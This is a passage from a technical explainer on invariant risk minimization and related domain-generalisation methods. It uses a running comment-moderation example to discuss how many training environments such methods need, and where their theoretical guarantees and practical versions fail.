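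Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a sufficient number of environments, but it was larger. As Rosenfeld and colleagues summarise the result, a representation of rank $r$ on a $d$-dimensional input needs about $d-r+d/r$ environments. In the example with two words, where $d=3$ and the ideal representation has $r=1$, this comes to five instead of three. The gap is much wider for images. With 10,000 pixels and a representation of rank 10, the formula gives 10,990 environments, even if only a handful of environmental features affect those pixels. The earlier theorem also doesn't establish what rank IRM's solution will have, or what happens when there are too few environments.

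Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM performed much like ordinary training, doing well on environments similar to the training ones and failing badly when the relation reversed. With more than six, it usually came close to the optimal invariant predictor. It occasionally did so with exactly six, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. But training was unstable, and IRM often ended up at the same solution as ordinary training unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

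These results all assume linear mixing. With non-linear mixing, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can look almost perfectly invariant in the training environments and still behave like an ordinarily trained one in new environments.

### How bad the wrong solution can be

A predictor could beat the optimal invariant predictor in training by adding a tiny amount of information from environmental features, and it might then do nearly as well elsewhere. Theorem 5.3 shows that the problem can be much worse than this. If $E\le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, there is a predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint and uses only environmental features. It makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment where

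$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}\ \ge\ |\beta_0|.$$

The first inequality compares how well the misleading feature and the invariant features separate the two classes, relative to their noise. In the two-word example, this becomes $\sqrt2>1$, and the predictor is the one in the last row of the table. It doesn't use threats, and it is right 92.1% of the time in training and 7.9% of the time on the parents' forum.

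The second inequality requires the classes to be reasonably balanced. Moderation data can violate it, although Rosenfeld and colleagues consider it almost trivial. With the same means and variances, the left side is 2.83. The condition holds if one comment in ten is abusive, since $|\beta_0|$ is then 2.20, but fails if one in fifty is, since $|\beta_0|$ is then 3.89. When it fails, the theorem gives no comparison for this particular predictor, but Theorem 5.1 still applies, and IRM still prefers some predictor that relies on environmental features.

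Rosenfeld and colleagues drew environmental means at random around a common centre to find out how often the first inequality holds. When the variances were 1, the inequality held until the number of environments reached roughly $d_e-d_c$, which would be about 90 with 100 environmental and 10 invariant features. A company with three websites would have far fewer environments than this, and a classifier that ignored every real reason for removing a comment could score better on the IRM objective than one that used all of them.

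### What $d_e$ means for text and images

Nobody can count the environmental features of a comment or a photograph. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have fewer environments than invariant features, and far more environmental features ($d_e$) than either. In slides for a talk on their paper, they say that having more than $d_e$ environments seems unachievable in practice.

The size of the input only sets an upper limit on the number of environmental features. If an engineer trains a linear classifier on 768 numbers that a language model computes for each comment, the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues allows at most 768 features, any number of which could be environmental. A classifier based on word counts could have thousands of environmental features, since the use of almost any word can vary between websites.

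But the words needn't vary independently. Suppose websites differ only in the age of their users, their topic and how formally people write. Thousands of words might then change from site to site, but the environmental means would vary in only three directions. With equal variances, four suitable websites would be enough to find a predictor that works on any other site that differs only in those three ways. So $d_e$ is better thought of as the number of independent ways future environments can differ from the training ones. The guarantee wouldn't cover a new site that differs in a fourth way.

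This also limits what a company can learn from its own data. The means of $E$ environments differ in at most $E-1$ directions, so data from three websites can reveal at most two directions of variation, even if there are many more. If the means of thirty websites differed in only six directions, that would be some evidence that $d_e$ is small, but the company would already have more environments than it needed.

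### Methods that need fewer environments

The lower limit of Rosenfeld and colleagues applies to IRM and several related methods. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) show in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that a different algorithm can succeed with fewer environments in the same model. Their method finds which directions of the input change between environments, removes them, and runs ordinary training on the rest, instead of penalising a representation during training.

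One version, ISR-Mean, calculates the average input of the positive class in each environment, then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages vary. The averages differ only because of the environmental features, so the directions in which they don't vary are the invariant ones. This needs $d_e+1$ environments, because $E$ averages can vary in at most $E-1$ directions. With only the gaming forum and the newspaper's site, ISR-Mean would delete the difference between the "trash" and "sheep" scores and keep their sum, as IRM does. ISR-Mean needs no condition on the variances and avoids IRM's difficult optimisation. It succeeds with two environments in the case with variances of 1 and 3, where IRM fails.

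The other version, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments, however many environmental features there are. It calculates the covariance matrix of the positive class in each environment and subtracts one from the other. The invariant features contribute equally to both matrices, so they cancel out, and the difference contains every environmental direction. No method could work with fewer than two environments, because a single environment gives no way to tell invariant features from environmental ones.

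ISR-Cov needs so few environments because it makes a strong assumption about the noise. The variance of the environmental features must differ between the two environments, and it must change for all of them together. If the "trash" score varied more on one site than on the other but the "sheep" score didn't, the subtraction would expose only "trash". When the variances are equal, as in the example with two words, the difference is zero and exposes nothing. With finite data, sampling noise can also hide a small difference in variance. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend combining the results from several pairs of environments when more than two are available.

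Wang and colleagues tested ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov on artificial data with five invariant and five environmental features, 10,000 examples per environment and between two and ten environments. ISR-Mean needed more than five environments to match a classifier that had been given the invariant features, IRM needed even more, and ISR-Cov needed only two. One of the original tests kept the variance constant across environments, so they made a new version in which it changed. The results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that real environments differ in the required way.

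They also applied the method to features from trained neural networks. In one dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the environments are water and land backgrounds. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 62.9%. ISR-Mean raised it to 76.1% and ISR-Cov to 82.5%. Group DRO alone reached 90.8%, and applying either version afterwards changed that by no more than half a point. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, ISR-Cov raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 46.4% to 79.7%, but average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.1%. Both backgrounds and both genders occur in the training data, so these scores show that the classifiers relied less on a known environmental feature, but don't measure accuracy in an unseen environment.

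*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extends the approach to problems with $k$ classes and reduces the number of environments needed to about $d_e/k+1$. With 100 environmental features and ten classes, it needs 11 environments instead of 101. The number falls because each environment has $k$ class averages, so $E$ environments provide up to $k(E-1)$ differences between environments instead of $E-1$. The averages of different classes have to move along different lines for this to work. In the two-class model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, they are mirror images, so the second class adds no information. The paper tests the method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

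### Iterative feature matching

*Iterative Feature Matching*, which Rosenfeld and Risteski also co-wrote, proves that a number of environments that grows with the logarithm of $d_e$ is enough for its own algorithm. Instead of assuming that all environmental features within an environment have the same variance, it gives each environment its own covariance matrix, which can be arbitrary as long as it includes an independent random component. This component ensures that environments differ in many ways at once. The paper also proves that, despite this variety, IRM can still fail whenever $E\le d_e$.

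The algorithm searches for the largest set of directions in which the covariance matrix within each class is the same across a small group of environments. It discards the other directions and repeats the search within those it kept, using a new group of environments. Matching covariances is a stricter requirement than IRM's, because all $k(k+1)/2$ separate entries in the covariance matrix of $k$ features must agree.

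A rough count shows why it helps to work in rounds. Suppose there are 1,000 environmental features and the first round should leave 500 directions. Choosing those directions involves 250,000 free parameters, and each environment after the first adds 125,250 equations. With three environments, the equations outnumber the free parameters, so a set of 500 environmental directions would not normally remain. Ruling out every single direction in one step would take 1,001 environments, because a single direction has 999 free parameters and each environment after the first adds only one equation. Halving 1,000 features down to one takes about ten rounds, which makes about 30 environments at three per round. The proof requires more environments per round, by logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant, so 30 is not guaranteed to be enough.

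The paper also describes an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under the same assumption, but calls it extremely brittle because it depends so closely on the details of the model. Iterative feature matching is also difficult to use in practice, because its stopping rule requires the number of invariant features as an input, and for real text that number, like $d_e$, is unknown.

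On Gaussian data with three invariant and 32 environmental features, the algorithm had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared, with three to 15 environments. A second test used handwritten digits with an added row of noise pixels whose covariance differed across 12 environments. The algorithm chooses its features without using the loss on the labels, and on these images that stage would have failed to pick features that identify the digit. The researchers therefore tested variants of CORAL that match features at several layers of a neural network. Matching at several layers worked better than matching only at the last, and CORAL needed far fewer environments than IRM or ordinary training. This supports the idea of matching in stages, but the algorithm with the guarantee has been tried only on data that closely follow its assumptions.

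*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) tries to make up for missing environments by assuming that, among examples with the same label, invariant features vary less than environmental ones, as measured by entropy. It adds a penalty to IRM for representations that vary a lot within a class. The tests include two-class problems from the same family of artificial data that Wang and colleagues used. With six environments, the new method averaged 84% and 90% accuracy on two versions of the problem, and IRM averaged 86% on both, with standard deviations of 17 to 19 points. If these problems also had five environmental features, six is the smallest number of environments above the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. With three environments, every method scored 51% or 52%, about as well as guessing.

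## Why do more problems appear with neural networks and finite data?

The rule that environments must outnumber environmental features comes from a model with linear mixing, an exact solution to IRM and infinite data. None of these conditions holds when engineers train a neural network on comments. The network can treat different regions of its input differently, IRMv1 only approximates IRM, and every average the method compares contains sampling error. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) notes that few mathematical guarantees connect IRM's two-level problem with low risk in the worst environment.

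### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues keeps the Gaussian features of their linear model but allows any mixing function that leaves the features recoverable. The proof constructs a misleading predictor by hand. Each comment is a point in the space of environmental features, and the comments from one site form two clusters, one abusive and one acceptable. The representation keeps only the invariant features inside a ball around each cluster. Outside the balls, it keeps all the features, and the predictions match those of ordinary training.

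With $d_e$ environmental features of variance 1 and balls of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, the share of training comments outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\left(-\frac{d_e\min(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right)$$

for any $\epsilon>1$. With 100 environmental features and $\epsilon=2$, this is $e^{-12.5}$, so the predictor differs from the optimal invariant predictor on fewer than 4 training inputs in a million. The IRMv1 penalty is of the order of $p_\epsilon^2$, about $10^{-11}$ before a factor that grows with $d_e$, so even a very large $\lambda$ hardly matters. On the few inputs outside the balls, ordinary training has the lower loss, so IRMv1 may prefer this predictor to the right one. A sample of 100,000 comments would probably contain none from outside the balls, and the data would then give no evidence of how the predictor behaves there.

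Comments from a new site can easily fall outside the balls. Suppose the centre of each class at the new site is 15 standard deviations from the centre of every ball, which takes a shift of only 1.5 standard deviations in each of the 100 features. With three training sites, more than 99.9% of the new comments then lie outside the balls, where the predictor relies on environmental features as much as an ordinarily trained one does.

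The theorem also covers sites where those features reverse. It assumes that the weights from ordinary training are reasonably good for the environmental features at every training site, with a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for how far they may deviate from the best direction. Let the new site's environmental mean be $-\sum_e\alpha_e\mu_e$, a reversed combination of the training means. If the new site is far from all the balls and

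$$\sum_e\alpha_e\|\mu_e\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2+|\beta_0|/2+\sigma_{\text{ERM}}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of the ordinary classifier's score, then the error exceeds 97.5% minus a small allowance for comments that still fall inside a ball. The inequality makes the reversed evidence outweigh the invariant features by at least two standard deviations of the score. An exact mirror image of one training site doesn't meet the distance condition, because its abusive comments lie in the ball around that site's acceptable ones.

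This result shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it, and gradient descent may have no tendency to form balls in a 100-dimensional space. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Still, the theorem means that a low IRMv1 score does not prove invariance. Each additional environment removes a possible misleading direction in the linear model, but here it only adds two more balls, and the guarantee extends no further than the space the balls cover. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered the whole space, ordinary training or group DRO would probably work just as well.

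### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1 can fail even with two input bits and exact averages. In a second version of their two-bit problem, Kamath and colleagues let the first bit agree with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The second bit agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The "linear form" of IRM in the table restricts $w$ to rescaling the predictions, and IRMv1 approaches this form as $\lambda$ grows.

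| Predictor | Prediction for $(+1,+1)$ | Prediction for $(+1,-1)$ | Loss, 80% environment | Loss, 75% environment | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear form relies on the second bit more than ordinary training does. To see why, let $a$ and $b$ be the two predictions in a row of the table, and let $\beta$ be the share of cases in which the second bit disagrees with the label. The gradient that IRMv1 penalises is

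$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta)+b^2(0.1+0.8\beta)-a(0.9-\beta)-b(\beta-0.1).$$

The gradient can be zero at two different values of $\beta$ only if $a=b$ or $a+b=1.25$. If $a=b$, the solutions are the zero predictor and the IRM predictor. If $a+b=1.25$, $a$ and $b$ are 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. These last two predictors satisfy the gradient condition at every $\beta$ although they use the second bit, and one of them has the lowest training loss of the four.

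They satisfy the condition because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the 80% environment, the average label is 0.946 when both bits are $+1$ and 0.385 when only the first is. The linear form's predictions are slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second. Scaling all predictions up would worsen the first and improve the second by the same amount. Full IRM would detect the problem, because retraining $w$ could adjust each prediction separately.

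All three predictors make the same yes-or-no decisions, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment, and only their confidence differs. When the two bits match, which happens in 18% of cases in the test environment, the linear form is 98% confident but right only half the time. An accuracy score would not reveal this overconfidence, which would matter to a company that removes comments automatically when the filter is confident enough.

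More training environments do not always help. If the second bit agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in every environment, IRMv1 with a large $\lambda$ returns the same wrong predictor however many environments there are. It returns the right one only if the average agreement rate across the training environments is between about 29% and 71%. Adding one site where the second bit usually disagrees with the label could therefore help more than adding a hundred where it usually agrees. The extra solutions exist only when the first bit is a strong signal, agreeing with the label more than about 85% of the time (or less than 15%). In the earlier example it agrees 75% of the time, so they don't exist and IRMv1 succeeds.

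Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on a Colored MNIST version of this problem. IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, although the calculation predicts that it should do worse. This may be because the networks didn't reach the exact optimum. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer with a network that processed the grey image and the colour separately, a design closer to the two-bit problem.

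When several invariant predictors exist, exact IRM can also select a poor one. In another example from the same paper, two features each have a stable relation to the label, but no invariant predictor can use both. One feature is equally informative everywhere and gives a loss of 0.47. The other gives a loss between about 0.455 and 0.50, depending on how often it is absent. If it is rarely absent in training, IRM selects it, and the resulting predictor may be almost useless in environments where the feature is often absent.

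### Sampling error

Kamath and colleagues prove that when inputs can take only finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough for exact IRM to identify every invariant predictor. As in the first two-bit example, there are only finitely many groupings of the inputs to rule out. The proof assumes that the probabilities in each environment are analytic functions of underlying parameters, which means that power series describe them locally. If the functions are merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the probabilities can follow a different pattern outside the range those environments cover.

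This reasoning requires exact averages, which no dataset provides. Even if 95% of comments containing a threat are abusive on every site, the observed rate might be 94.6% on one site and 95.3% on another. No single prediction is then exactly the best on both, so the feature fails IRM's condition even though it is invariant.

Kamath and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three environments. The first bit agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three, while the second agrees 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. With these exact rates, IRM and its linear form both found an invariant predictor. When they changed the rates by up to half a percentage point to imitate sampling error, the linear form returned the predictor that always outputs zero. Errors of this size are typical with about 7,500 examples per environment.

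IRMv1 can tolerate some error if $\lambda$ is neither too small nor too large. In this example, $\lambda$ must exceed about 40 for the predictor that uses only the first bit to score better than the ERM predictor. Above about 7,300, the zero predictor scores better than both on the altered data. With a tenth as many examples, the squared sampling errors would be about ten times as large, and the upper limit would fall to about 730. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists collapse to uninformative features among the ways invariant training fails.

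### When IRM should beat ordinary training

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much data ERM and IRM each need when IRM's gradient condition has to hold only approximately. The amounts depend on why the environmental features correlate with the label.

Under covariate shift, both methods approach the same predictor as the amount of data grows, and for large classes of models they need almost the same number of examples.

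However, when an environmental feature is an effect of the label, or a hidden cause affects both, ordinary training keeps using the feature even with infinite data. An angry reply, for example, may be an effect of abuse. IRM instead gets close to the ideal predictor, at a distance proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the slack in the gradient condition. The number of examples it needs grows as $1/s^2$, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as much data.

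However, this guarantee also needs many environments. For a linear model with $n$ inputs, $2n$ suitable environments are enough, and for a polynomial model of degree $p$ the number grows as $n^p$. With 100 inputs, a linear model needs 200 environments and a quadratic one needs on the order of 10,000. A company with three websites would have far too few environments, even if it had enough comments.

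The distinction was tested on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. IRM and ordinary training performed similarly under covariate shift. IRM did better in the three versions where colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. With a hidden cause alone, IRM's test error was 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing, while ordinary training's was 70%.

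Moderation is close to covariate shift when all sites have the same rules, so this analysis gives little reason to expect IRM to help there. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for handling changes in where data come from, adds that IRM's performance depends on the sample size and on how common and strong the misleading correlation is.

### Features that identify the environment

IRM compares environments only on feature values that occur in more than one of them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that a neural network can satisfy IRM's invariance condition by learning features whose values do not overlap between environments.

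If, as in the earlier example, 90% of comments with "trash" are abusive on the gaming forum and 60% are on the video site, IRM's condition rules out using the word on its own. But suppose the representation also records the topic, and the two sites have no topics in common. The classifier can then predict 0.9 for "trash" in a comment about games and 0.6 in a comment about videos. Each prediction is the best one on the only site where it applies, so the condition holds and the IRMv1 penalty is zero. Neither topic appears on the parents' forum, so training doesn't determine how the classifier will treat the word there.

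Guo and colleagues expect this when the environmental features, the environment and the label are more strongly correlated with one another than the invariant features are with the label. In their experiments, IRM's performance could fall dramatically under these conditions. Adding sites doesn't solve the problem if each has its own recognisable topics. Distribution matching addresses it by penalising features that reveal the site, but has the difficulties with label shift described earlier.

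A network that fits its training data perfectly can also reduce the penalty to zero. The gradient for squared loss, given earlier, contains the factor $\Phi(X)-Y$, which is zero for every comment if the network reproduces every training label, whichever features it used. Raising $\lambda$ then has no effect. *Malign Overfitting: Interpolation Can Provably Preclude Invariance* (2022) addresses this problem, using "interpolation" to mean a perfect fit to the training data.

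*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also finds that IRMv1 overfits when training environments are limited. It proposes extrapolating the penalty to artificial distributions beyond the training ones, and reports that this works in small simulations and with overparameterised networks. Extrapolation can exaggerate the differences between three websites, but it seems unlikely to reveal a kind of difference that doesn't already exist between them.

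### The information bottleneck

Another failure occurs when the invariant features fully determine the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with one invariant bit that equals the label and one environmental bit that usually matches it. A linear classifier makes no training errors as long as it gives the invariant bit more weight than the environmental one. If the loss counts only errors, all such classifiers satisfy IRM's condition, even with infinitely many environments. They can still fail if the environmental feature takes more extreme values in a new environment. For example, a filter that gives "trash" a small weight may work on every training site and then flag a harmless comment that repeats the word ten times.

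The proposed fix is an *information bottleneck*, which favours representations that keep as little information as possible while still predicting the label. If the two bits match 90% of the time, keeping both takes 1.47 bits of information, while keeping only the invariant one takes 1 bit. In practice, the method adds a third term, $\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$, to the IRMv1 objective to penalise the variance of the classifier's output, with weight $\gamma$.

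The invariance penalty is still necessary with the bottleneck. If a label really depends on a combination of two features, but a single environmental feature predicts it almost as well, the bottleneck favours the environmental feature because it is simpler.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues compared the methods on two versions of Colored MNIST. In one, the digit fully determines the label, and colour correlates with the label only because of how the researchers selected the images. The other is the original version, in which a quarter of the labels are flipped.

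| Test accuracy | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRMv1 | IRMv1 with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit determines label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Original version | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |

The bottleneck accounts for the improvement in the first row, and the invariance penalty accounts for most of the improvement in the second. For a linear classification model in which the invariant features determine the label apart from random noise, the paper proves that the bottleneck works without a minimum number of environments, provided the training data cover the full range of the invariant features. If a new site can have threats of a kind that no training site contained, no algorithm can guarantee success in this model. When the environmental features carry additional information about the label, the paper proves a guarantee for linear regression that requires more than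 $2d$ environments for a $d$-dimensional input.

In one of the paper's artificial tests, every method had an error of 48% or 49% with three environments. With six, IRMv1 had an error of 14% alone and 19% with the bottleneck, so having enough environments still matters. In a different test, where the invariant features determined the label, IRMv1 with the bottleneck had an error of 0% with three environments but 43% with six, while ordinary training with the bottleneck had 2%. The combined method can therefore get worse with more environments, possibly because its two penalties are hard to balance. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues accept that criticisms of IRMv1 also apply to their method, which includes the same penalty.

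### A different invariance condition

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, replace the condition itself. IRM requires the average label, given the prediction, to be the same in every environment. Their method, MRI, requires the average prediction, given the label, to be the same. The practical version, MRI-v1, compares one number per environment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\Phi(X)\,Y\right]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}\left[\Phi(X)\,Y\right]\quad\text{for all training environments } e,e'.$$

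This solves the two-bit case in which IRMv1 fails. The average in that case is $a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1)$, which is the same at two values of $\beta$ only if $a=b$. The best predictor with $a=b$ gives 0.8 for both inputs, as exact IRM does, and two environments are enough to find it.

MRI-v1 is also easier to optimise in linear problems. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that the IRMv1 penalty is generally non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. Huh and Baidya examined a regression problem with one invariant feature, one environmental feature and two environments. Four solutions satisfied IRMv1's conditions, and most training runs missed the right one. Requiring the gradients to be equal instead of zero still allowed a misleading solution with a lower training loss. MRI-v1 had only the right solution, and every run found it.

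*Moment Alignment* (2025) uses a related approach that matches both the gradients and the second derivatives of the loss across environments. With squared loss and a single multiplier $w$, the second derivative is the average of $\Phi(X)^2$, and the gradient is that average minus the average of $\Phi(X)\,Y$. Matching both therefore implies the MRI-v1 condition, but matching gradients alone does not.

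Huh and Baidya also tested a Colored MNIST problem in which the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 100% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. They trained IRMv1 with the usual fixed penalty and with an *augmented Lagrangian*, which gradually penalises unmet conditions more heavily. The reference network in the table was trained on images whose colour was unrelated to the label.

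| Method | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, fixed penalty | 52% | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 91% | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 90% | 0.29 |
| Reference network | 94% | 0.24 |

Much of IRMv1's poor accuracy here came from the optimiser, because the fixed penalty often produced a network that always output zero. With the better optimiser, IRMv1 matched MRI-v1 in accuracy but had a much higher loss. As in the two-bit case, its decisions were mostly right, but its confidence still depended on the environmental feature.

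MRI-v1 doesn't reduce the number of environments needed. Its guarantee for linear problems requires more environments than environmental features, although it doesn't need the Gaussian noise or two-class labels that Rosenfeld and colleagues assume. In the earlier example with "trash" and "sheep", the sum of the two scores has the same average for each label on both training sites, so MRI-v1 would keep it, as IRM does. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM in text classification, stresses that IRM works only if the misleading correlations vary across the training environments.

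MRI also assumes that the class frequencies and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in every environment. A newspaper's site and a gaming forum with different rates of abuse would violate this assumption. Huh and Baidya found that neither IRMv1 nor MRI-v1 did significantly better than ordinary training on two collections of real photographs whose environments overlap little.

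## What can success on a few environments say about the next one?

The limits in the last two sections apply to particular methods, chiefly IRM, and another method might need fewer environments. Dwork and colleagues ask how many environments any method needs to keep the error at or below $\tau$ in all but a small share $\gamma$ of environments. The training data come from $n$ environments drawn at random from the population.

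The analysis assumes that at least one of the classifiers under consideration has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment, where $\alpha$ is a safety margin. Apart from this assumption, environments may differ in any way, and no features need to be invariant.

### The domain shattering dimension

The answer depends on how freely success in one environment can go together with failure in another. A class of classifiers *shatters* a set $S$ of environments if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, the class contains a classifier $h_E$ with

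$$R^e(h_E)<\tau-\alpha\ \text{ for } e\in E,\qquad R^e(h_E)>\tau\ \text{ for } e\in S\setminus E.$$

The *domain shattering dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

For example, let $\tau$ be 30% and $\alpha$ 10 percentage points. On the gaming forum, 40% of comments contain "trash", and on the newspaper's site, 40% contain "sheep". All of these comments are abusive, and all others are acceptable. Each word appears on only one of these two sites. The class contains four classifiers, which differ in the words they flag.

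| Words flagged | Error, gaming forum | Error, newspaper's site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| "Trash" | 0% | 40% |
| "Sheep" | 40% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Every combination of success and failure occurs, so the class shatters the two sites. If there were ten sites, each with its own insult, and the class had a classifier for every subset of the ten insults, the dimension would be at least ten. Knowing a classifier's results on nine of those sites would then not help predict its result on the tenth.

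Dwork and colleagues prove an upper limit for the method that picks the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training environment, much as group DRO does. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the share of environments where this classifier's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $d$ is the dimension. Ordinary training has no such guarantee. If one classifier has an error of 30% everywhere and another has 0% in half of the environments and 50% in the rest, ordinary training prefers the second because its average is 25%.

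They also prove that no method can guarantee a share below the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, so the two limits match up to a factor of $\log^2 n$. The lower limit needs a slightly larger family of environments, because in the two-word example an engineer who knew that both words were insults could flag both without any training data. The proof pairs each site with a counterpart that has reversed labels, diluted with comments that every classifier gets right. Only one site of each pair exists, and no classifier can do well enough on both. Most random draws return an easy site that gives no information about the pairs, so a method must often guess which site of a pair exists.

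### What five environments guarantee

The upper limit on the share of environments where the classifier fails contains an unspecified constant. Even if the constant and the dimension were both 1, the limit from five environments would be 112% at 95% confidence, which guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 10% would take about 385 environments. The number actually needed may be much smaller, since the factor of $\log^2 n$ may come from the proof technique.

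The lower limit is more informative when there are few environments. The inequalities in its proof imply that, with five environments, no method can guarantee a failing share below 9% at 95% confidence, even if the dimension is 1. If the dimension is ten or more, no method can guarantee a share below 12.5% at any confidence above 75%. These figures apply to the difficult populations in the proof and to an error threshold slightly below $\tau$. A real population of websites may be easier, but a company can't easily check this because the dimension is generally hard to compute.

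The *VC dimension* of a class of classifiers is the largest number of single examples that the class can label in every possible way. If it is $v$, the domain shattering dimension is at most on the order of $v\log(1/\alpha)$. Any class that is learnable from a finite number of examples is therefore also learnable from a finite number of environments. But linear classifiers on 768 numbers have a VC dimension of 769, so the general guarantee could require thousands of websites. The logarithm is sometimes unavoidable. For example, classifiers that compare a single score with a threshold have a VC dimension of 1, but with a margin of one percentage point they can shatter four environments.

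The guarantee depends on this margin. Tsibulsky and colleagues count successes and failures by environment without a margin. Their classifiers return a set of labels, which for a comment could be "abusive", "acceptable" or both. An environment counts as a failure if the sets leave out either label too often when it is the true one. They prove that linear classifiers with at least two input features can then shatter any number of environments, so no finite number of training environments ensures that every classifier's failure rate in them is close to its rate in the population.

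A finite number of training environments is again enough if the inputs in each class are Gaussian and their covariance matrices differ between environments only by a scale factor. For ten features, two labels, 95% confidence and failure allowed in 10% of environments, the formula gives about 5,500 training environments, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

Far fewer environments are enough if they are known to be alike. Suppose every classifier's error in any environment is within $\alpha/2$ of its error in some reference environment. Then no class can shatter two environments, so the dimension is at most 1. Under this assumption, one training environment is enough, because a classifier with an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ in that environment has an error of at most $\tau$ in every other. A dimension of 1 alone doesn't guarantee this, since the 9% limit above also applies when the dimension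 is 1.

Dwork and colleagues give one condition for environments to be alike. If all sites have the same moderation rules and no kind of comment is more than twice as common on one site as on another, a classifier's error can at most double between sites. An error of 5% on the newspaper's site would mean at most 10% on the parents' forum. Real websites rarely meet this condition. For example, comments about nappies are far more than twice as common on the parents' forum as on the newspaper's site. Wang and colleagues also limit how far environments can differ from a common reference.

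### Few different environments or many similar ones

A company that can choose its training sites might do better by picking sites that differ strongly than by sampling at random. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) reports a result by Zheng and Teng that a few training environments can be enough if they differ greatly. According to Zheng, the result measures these differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if one site has a kind of comment that never appears on another.

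In the two-bit problem of Kamath and colleagues, for example, one site where the unreliable bit usually disagrees with the label could help more than a hundred where it agrees. But large differences aren't always enough. If the environmental means in the earlier example with scores for "trash" and "sheep" were ten times as large, $(20,0)$ and $(0,20)$, the sites would differ far more, but the sum of the two scores would still have the same mean on both. IRM would still use the sum, and the resulting classifier would look even more accurate in training. Ruling out the sum requires a site that differs in a new direction.

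Zheng's own result, in an unreviewed preprint from September 2026, concerns the number of examples needed from each environment. It has the form

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{A}{E}+B,$$

where $E$ is the number of training environments and $A$ and $B$ depend on the desired accuracy and the class of classifiers. With one set of Zheng's illustrative values, this means about 840 comments from each of five sites and at least 100 per site however many sites there are.

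The proof relies on the false claim that a single classifier trained on all the environments has an average training loss no higher than that of classifiers fitted separately to each one. The reverse is true, because each separate classifier only has to fit its own environment. If two sites have identical comments with opposite labels, separate classifiers can be right every time, while any shared classifier is wrong half the time on average. In this case, the theorem would wrongly imply that the shared classifier's loss approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

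If the same classifier is best in every environment, the theorem is true but uninformative. It limits how much worse the shared classifier does in training than the best one, but a classifier chosen for the lowest training loss can't do any worse. The proof also uses an inequality meant for classifiers fixed in advance, although these classifiers are fitted to the same data. The extension to unseen environments adds a term for their distance from the training environments, which nobody can measure beforehand. Zheng also reports no experiments, so the formula is a poor basis for deciding how many comments to collect.

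### Testing on an environment left out

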